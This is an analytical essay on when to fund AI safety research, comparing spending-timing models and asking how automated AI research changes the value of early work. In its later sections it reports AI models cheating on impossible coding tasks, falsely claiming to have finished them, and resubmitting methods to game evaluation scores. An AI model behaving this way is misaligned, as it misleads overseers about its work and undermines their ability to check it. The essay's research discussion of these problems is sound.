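Without a deadline, interest is the only reason to wait. Cotton-Barratt's comparison of spending a dollar now with investing it for a year, which also led him to the three-factor framework, implies that a sole funder with logarithmic returns should spend until the total reaches

z = kB/i.

Here z is all the money ever spent on the problem, k is its tractability, B is the annual benefit of a solution and i is the real interest rate.

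He sets i at 3% and k at 1/15. If a solution is worth $1 billion a year, the funder should bring the total to $2.2 billion immediately, then spend nothing more as long as k, B and i stay the same.

Cotton-Barratt noted that i should also include changes in the cost of research. If research gets 2% cheaper each year, the effective rate is 5%, and the best total falls to $1.3 billion. He also considered a benefit that grows at rate i. The best total then has to grow at the same rate, so annual spending is i × kB/i, or kB. If k is 1/15, that is about 7% of the annual benefit.

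The same reasoning works for other curves. If an extra dollar has a c/z^β chance of success, the best total is (cB/i)^(1/β). Doubling the annual benefit doubles this total under logarithmic returns (β = 1), quadruples it at β = 0.5, and raises it by 41% at β = 2. Under linear returns (β = 0), the funder should spend either everything at once or nothing.

### Dickens's model

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), Michael Dickens asked how quickly donors should spend on AI safety when they know neither the date of AGI nor the amount of research needed. He gave both a lognormal distribution. In his model, donors decide each decade how much to spend, and they invest the rest. If they have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. Otherwise humanity goes extinct and they get nothing.

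With a median AGI date of about 2050, then roughly three decades away, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards if AGI had not arrived. With a median 100 years away, the best rate was zero for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

This model applies the logarithm to leftover money, not to the returns to research. The logarithm keeps spending low because donors who survive want money left over. In an earlier version, Dickens minimised only the chance of extinction. Donors in that version spent a much larger share each decade, and with short timelines and low investment returns they spent their entire remaining budget around the decade of greatest risk. Both versions used a lognormal belief about how much research is needed, so the returns curve did not cause the large difference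 in spending.

A reader, William Kiely, objected that a little extra money after friendly AGI would be trivial compared with avoiding extinction. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI. He included the value of leftover money because the link between short timelines and faster spending is more convincing if it holds even when donors have other uses for their money.

Dickens also adapted the model to labour by treating recruitment and training as the investment. In his example, the current workforce could supply 1% of the median requirement, recruitment and training had a 20% return, and the median AGI date was 2050. The best plan was to put all labour into recruitment and training until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. The curve may contribute to this delay, because returns under a lognormal belief diminish slowly when effort is far below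 the median difficulty, which weakens the case for starting early.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) has the most detailed spending model. In it, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence together produce "preparedness", and the chance of success if AGI arrives is a logistic function of preparedness. (The paper's technical description misprints the logistic formula by omitting the reciprocal, but its simplified version has it right.) The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises the chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with later success discounted by 2% a year.

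Their results are based on funding estimates from 2022. They assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI risk, out of roughly $32 billion in the effective altruism community. More than half of the $32 billion was the estimated wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the results were published. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3% of capital a year.

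The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of capital per year. Cook and Corlouer's cases differ only in the arrival dates and the logistic curve. The hard case has ranges for the later dates because their text gives conflicting figures.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
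| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A harder problem raises early spending if AGI is likely to come soon and lowers it if AGI is likely to come late, partly because of the shape of the logistic curve. The funder needs about 5 more units of preparedness for an even chance of success in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case. In the hard case, an extra unit is worth 6.5 times as much at the middle of the curve as at the start, compared with 1.3 times in the easy case.

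With a 2040 or 2050 median, the funder in the hard case can let the money grow and use it later to reach the steep part of the curve. With a 2030 median, savings will probably come too late, and a harder problem needs more work before the deadline. Cook and Corlouer described a "sweet spot": a funder who can reach the steep part in time should spend quickly until they get there, while one who will stay on the flat part whatever they spend should spend more steadily.

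In the model, saving was occasionally the better choice even with a median AGI date of 2030. In one such case, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately was only 0.1%, and a unit of preparedness was worth 250 times as much at the middle of the curve as at the start. This case also used a lower discount rate and made it easier to replace influence with research, so the curve was only one of the causes.

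### The effect of a larger budget

Cook and Corlouer also found that a richer funder should spend a larger share of their money early. A funder with ten times the money can aim for the steep part of the curve right away, while one with a tenth of the money should save to reach it later.

A logarithmic curve with a constant β has no steep section that a larger budget could reach. In the two-date example, the best share is therefore 90% whether the budget is $1 million or $1 billion, as long as the totals stay within the bounds and nobody else is spending. When the difficulty is known, the budget matters as much as it does in Cook and Corlouer's model. If the difficulty is 1.2, a funder with a budget of 1 should spend no more than 60% now, while a funder with a budget of 1.5 should spend at least 80%.

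With the default inputs, multiplying the starting money by ten had a growing effect on the discounted chance of success:

| Starting money compared with the 2022 estimate | Discounted chance of success |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 4% |
| One tenth | 9% |
| The same | 32% |
| Ten times | 67% |

Logarithmic returns to money would add the same number of percentage points at each step, but here the steps add about 5, 22 and 35 points. On average, each dollar still adds less than the one before, so β for starting money is between 0 and 1 over this range.

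### Diminishing returns within each year

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a year's research output is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending increases output by only 23%. Ignoring interest and depreciation, spreading a fixed sum over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it all in one. If returns depend instead on cumulative effort, the total is the same however people spread the work over time.

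The two-date example isolates this difference. If the chance of success is proportional to cumulative spending to the power 0.3, β is 0.7 and the funder should spend 86% now. If each date's spending instead produces research equal to that spending to the power 0.3, and the chance of success is proportional to total research, the funder should spend 58% now. Both cases use the same exponent, but in the second, returns diminish separately at each date, which favors a more even split.

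"Diminishing returns" can therefore be a reason to spend either faster or more slowly. A higher β for cumulative effort moves spending earlier in the two-date example, but in Cook and Corlouer's model, faster diminishing returns within each year lowered the best early spending rate. Diminishing returns within a year are realistic when a field has too few experienced people to absorb a sudden increase in money, but they aren't evidence of how hard the problem is.

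Slower growth of the funder's capital also lowered the best spending rate, although it raises the share to spend now in the two-date example. A likely reason for the lower rate is that a funder who expects less growth has to spend less of today's money to keep yearly spending fairly even.

### How far to trust the spending rates

For a 2050 median, spending peaks at about 3% a year in Dickens's model, while Cook and Corlouer's gives 5–15% for the first decade. This gap can't be attributed to the lognormal and logistic curves, because the models differ in other ways too. Cook and Corlouer's gives no value to leftover money, discounts later success, includes influence as well as research, and assumes that capital grows by 20% a year at first. Showing the curve's effect would require comparisons that change only the curve.

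Cook and Corlouer's estimates are also very rough. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it does not explicitly include research the funder did not pay for. As in the two-date example, that research could change the decision completely.

When Cook later included uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These rates are much lower than the 25–35% for a 2030 median, but they come from few samples and allow for some last-minute spending.

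The gains from following the best schedule also varied widely. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These are relative improvements, so a 39% gain would raise a 10% chance to about 14%.

The model's results for a "fire alarm", a period when the funder knows that AGI is close, are less reliable than its main results, which leave out the alarm. A six-month warning in which the funder could spend a tenth of their money improved the outcome by 36%. But the model uses an exponent of 0.05 for research spending during the alarm and 0.3 before it, so the comparison depends on the units of money. Ignoring any effect of earlier research, spending $100 million during the alarm is about three times less productive than spending it beforehand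 if the model measures money in millions of dollars, and 100 times less productive if it uses single dollars.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent work often leaves out a returns curve for cumulative effort. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), Dickens aimed to donate the same amount every year until the "singularity", after which he assumed his money would no longer matter. If the singularity were equally likely to come in five or ten years, he would donate 15% of his starting wealth annually for five years and 5% annually for the next five. With a seven-year median, the model's donation rate was about 20% a year at first and lower later.

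Dickens chose equal donations because early ones can have compounding effects and later ones benefit from better information. This rule does not follow from a returns curve for cumulative effort. Without investment returns, money spent in the first five years counts under both deadlines, and money spent later counts only under the ten-year one. If only the total mattered, he should spend everything in the first five years, but his rule leaves a quarter unspent.

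A reader argued that investment returns were too important to leave out and that funds specialising in AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that he usually assumed 5% after inflation and that a few exceptional years were no reason to expect more. In the two-date example, if the dates are five years apart and savings earn 5% a year, the funder should spend everything now under all four curves. If savings earn 50% a year, the best share to spend now falls to 3% for β = 0.5, 35% for logarithmic returns and 72% for β = 2.

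Forethought reached different conclusions for money and labour without choosing a curve. It judged that efforts to reduce the risk of AI takeover have the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work best suited to the shorter end and funding to the longer end. It doubted that projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before a very early deadline, because new organisations take time to start and researchers take time to train. This constraint is a strong form of the yearly limit in Cook and Corlouer's model.

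*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the chance of a safe AGI depends only on how long safety research lasts. The chance is almost zero if developers deploy AGI immediately, and it rises toward certainty as they wait longer, with diminishing returns. Extra money has no effect unless it buys more time. The paper leaves the best deployment date for future research, so it gives no spending schedule.

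Gan's paper on compute allocation studies timing over an 18-month period of rapid AI progress. A lab cannot save computing power for later, so it must choose when to divert it from customers to safety. Gan found that safety should receive more computing power relative to customers early in the period than later. Safety knowledge gained early reduces danger for more of the period, and customers value extra computing power more as AI models improve. In the baseline scenario, this approach reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and reduced the services customers received during the period by 11.5%.

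In older economic growth models, which Gan cites, society moves resources towards safety as it gets richer. Gan gives three reasons for the opposite result: the limit on lost services treats every date equally, the danger ends with the 18-month period, and safety learning depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount. Under the last assumption, a 5% share produces no more safety knowledge after a year than at the start, even though the lab's computing power has quadrupled, so waiting brings no equivalent of investment returns.

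Gan's companion paper considers a stricter plan, in which the lab puts all its computing power into safety before it resumes development. The aim is to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1% and delay no stage of development by more than a year. At the baseline productivity of safety research, the plan of this type with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. A later pause could be more productive if stronger models make safety research easier, but it cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

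## What happens to the value of early research if AI later does most of it?

AI systems may eventually do far more safety research than people have done. Today's work would then be a small part of the total completed by the deadline. An early researcher-year changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise fall just short of what the problem requires, so how much value early work loses depends on the returns curve.

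Suppose AI raises cumulative effort from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 shortly before the deadline. An extra year of early work then raises the total from 10,000 to 10,001, instead of from 1,000 to 1,001. Under logarithmic returns, that extra year is worth a tenth as much as it would have been without the AI research. It is worth about a third as much at β = 0.5, a hundredth as much at β = 2, and the same amount under linear returns.

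Suppose there is a 20% chance that the deadline comes before AI does this work, while the total is still 1,000. Under logarithmic returns, the early unit then keeps 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of its original value, on average across the two possible deadlines. About 71% of that value (0.2 of the 0.28) comes from the early deadline.

| | β = 0 (linear) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 (logarithmic) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
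| Value kept if the total certainly rises tenfold | 100% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| Value kept with a 20% chance that the deadline comes first | 100% | 45% | 28% | 21% |
| Share of that value from the early deadline | 20% | 44% | 71% | 96% |

The increase could be much larger than tenfold. In one scenario from the AI company Anthropic, reported by The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. But a hundredfold increase in yearly work raises the cumulative total by much less. If a field works at a steady rate for 20 years and AI then does 100 years' worth of work in one year, the total rises sixfold.

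Even if the total did rise a hundredfold, the early unit would keep 21% of its value under logarithmic returns, because there is a 20% chance that the deadline comes before the rise. Once planners expect a very large increase, the early unit's value depends more on that chance than on the exact size of the increase.

A planner who thinks the problem is very hard should expect early research to lose less of its value. In the earlier lognormal example, with a median difficulty of 100,000 researcher-years, the marginal chance falls by a factor of only 2.2 as total research grows from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, so an early unit keeps about 45% of its value.

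### What is a researcher-year of AI work?

These calculations count AI and human work in the same units. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that how much human work a given amount of AI work can replace depends heavily on the task.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each problem, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small AI model and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and a separate evaluator scored the results. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

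Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model the agents ran on.

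Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. These agents also ran Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

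The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research design. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. The sample was very small, at two questions, and the graders knew AI had written the papers.

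An hour of AI work may therefore be worth more than a human hour when results can be scored reliably, and very little when the task is deciding what to test. If a solution needs both kinds of work, adding the hours overstates progress. Suppose AI does three quarters of a project ten times as fast, while the other quarter still takes as long as before. The whole project takes 32.5% as long, so output rises about threefold instead of tenfold. Under logarithmic returns, an early unit of research keeps roughly a third of its value instead of a tenth.

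### Sequence and duplication

Starting early is more valuable when research steps must be done in order. Suppose a solution needs ten years of such steps at human speed, and AI takes over the work two years before the deadline and does it four times as fast. AI can complete eight years' worth of steps, so people must finish the first two years' worth beforehand. If they don't, running more AI systems in parallel cannot make up the difference. Adding more people to a step already under way may not help either.

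Slow experiments create the same problem. The agents in Chen's study could test about 150 methods per problem because each test took half an hour. If each test took two days, five agents would need about 60 days to test that many. Chen and colleagues warned that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, so safety research may speed up less than capabilities research.

Cook and Corlouer varied how the cost of research changes in their spending model as knowledge accumulates. In one case, research was sequential and became more expensive because progress depended on a few difficult steps. In another, it became cheaper because earlier results let more people work in parallel. Both changes raised the best early spending rate. They had not expected this for sequential research and left the explanation to later work.

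Duplication among AI workers also raises the value of early work, because it reduces the amount of useful work done later. If AI does 9,000 researcher-years of work but only a fifth of it is new, total useful effort rises from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,800. Under logarithmic returns, a unit of early work then keeps 36% of the value it would have had without the AI work.

Early research is worth less if AI would repeat it anyway. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which AI agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference to performance. Such ideas may be easy for AI to replace, at least on problems with good benchmarks.

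### Checking the results

AI research adds little if people cannot check it. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Slow checking limits the amount of useful AI work, which raises the value of early research, especially research into better ways of checking. AI may take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems rerun published studies from their code and data. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

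A study's conclusion can be wrong even if rerunning the study gives the same result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment involves many judgements that people make badly, such as how far a test on a weak model applies to a stronger one. Training agents to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. If the errors in a set of similar studies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 studies is as informative as averaging about nine independent ones. Averaging 1,000 is as informative as averaging about ten, so the tenfold increase in research would add almost no evidence.

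Undetected errors can also lower the value of early work. If a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system, even sound earlier research may be wasted.

### Work that goes out of date and work that helps AI

Early research is worth less if it loses relevance before AI takes over the research. If it loses 20% of its relevance each year and AI takes over the research in five years, only a third of its relevance is left by then. In the example with a 20% chance of an early deadline, this lowers the early unit's value under logarithmic returns from 0.28 to about 0.23, provided the unit is still fully relevant at the early deadline. The early-deadline case then accounts for 88% of the value, up from 71%.

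Work that makes later research more productive can be worth much more than direct research. Suppose an early researcher-year makes 9,000 researcher-years of AI work 0.1% more productive, which adds the equivalent of nine researcher-years. If there is an 80% chance that AI does this work before the deadline, the value under logarithmic returns is 0.8 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.72, compared with 0.28 for direct research. Any improvement above about 0.04% beats direct research, even if it has no value when the deadline comes early. If returns diminish faster, at β = 2, direct research is better, at 0.21 compared with 0.07.

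Benchmarks and published research may help in this way. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial literature review from one test, the share of the possible safety improvement that the agents achieved fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum where agents shared results reduced it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition was run only once, so these differences could be partly luck. Agents that worked towards a single benchmark also failed to find methods that generalised, which suggests that a varied set of tests is valuable. But tests also go out of date, because they become too easy for more capable models.

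### How much has AI sped up research so far?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic measured these figures itself, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for measuring them.

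Most of that work was not safety research. During one week in July, safety research accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research needs little of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a more independent estimate in November 2026 after an 11-week review. Scores for Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that figure.

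Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Individual productivity can rise much more than a company's overall progress. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions properly.

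Faster AI progress may also bring the deadline closer. Suppose a field does 1,000 researcher-years of work a year and has ten years left. If AI doubles the speed of both safety research and AI development, the field does 2,000 a year but has only five years. The total by the deadline is still 10,000, so an early unit of research keeps its full value. If AI development doubles in speed but safety research speeds up by only 50%, the total falls to 7,500 and an early unit becomes a third more valuable under logarithmic returns. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not capture the relative speed of safety and capabilities research.

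### Should people leave safety research to AI?

Bowkis and colleagues describe a common plan for handing alignment research over to AI, based on proposals by Leike in 2022 and by Carlsmith and Clymer in 2025. Developers first build agents that can do experimental work and confirm that they are not secretly pursuing other goals. These agents help make the next generation safe, which then helps with the one after. People hand over more of the research as the agents improve. The plan relies on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last, so that the existing agents can solve its safety problems.

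Chen and colleagues tried one such step by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

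The lower cost of AI research is another argument for waiting. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. In the example with a 20% chance of an early deadline, a dollar saved for later must buy 3.5 times as much research to match a dollar spent now under logarithmic returns, 1.8 times as much at β = 0.5, and 26 times as much at β = 2. A 37-fold price difference would be enough in all three cases if an hour of agent work were as useful as an hour of human work. But funders can already use these agents for the tasks they do well, so waiting makes sense only for tasks that AI cannot do yet, and nobody knows how much those will cost.

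The main argument against relying on AI to do most alignment research later is that alignment offers few safe chances to learn from mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

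The research experiments found less cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Neither result rules out the unintentional errors that go undetected, which concern Bowkis and colleagues.

Even supporters of automation see important work for people to do now. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They also point out that agents have no target to optimize for when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

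Planners who are unsure whether AI will do useful safety research can average over the possibilities. If AI is equally likely to raise useful effort tenfold or to add nothing, a unit of early research keeps 55% of its value under logarithmic returns, even without any chance of an earlier deadline. It keeps 66% at β = 0.5 and just over half at β = 2.
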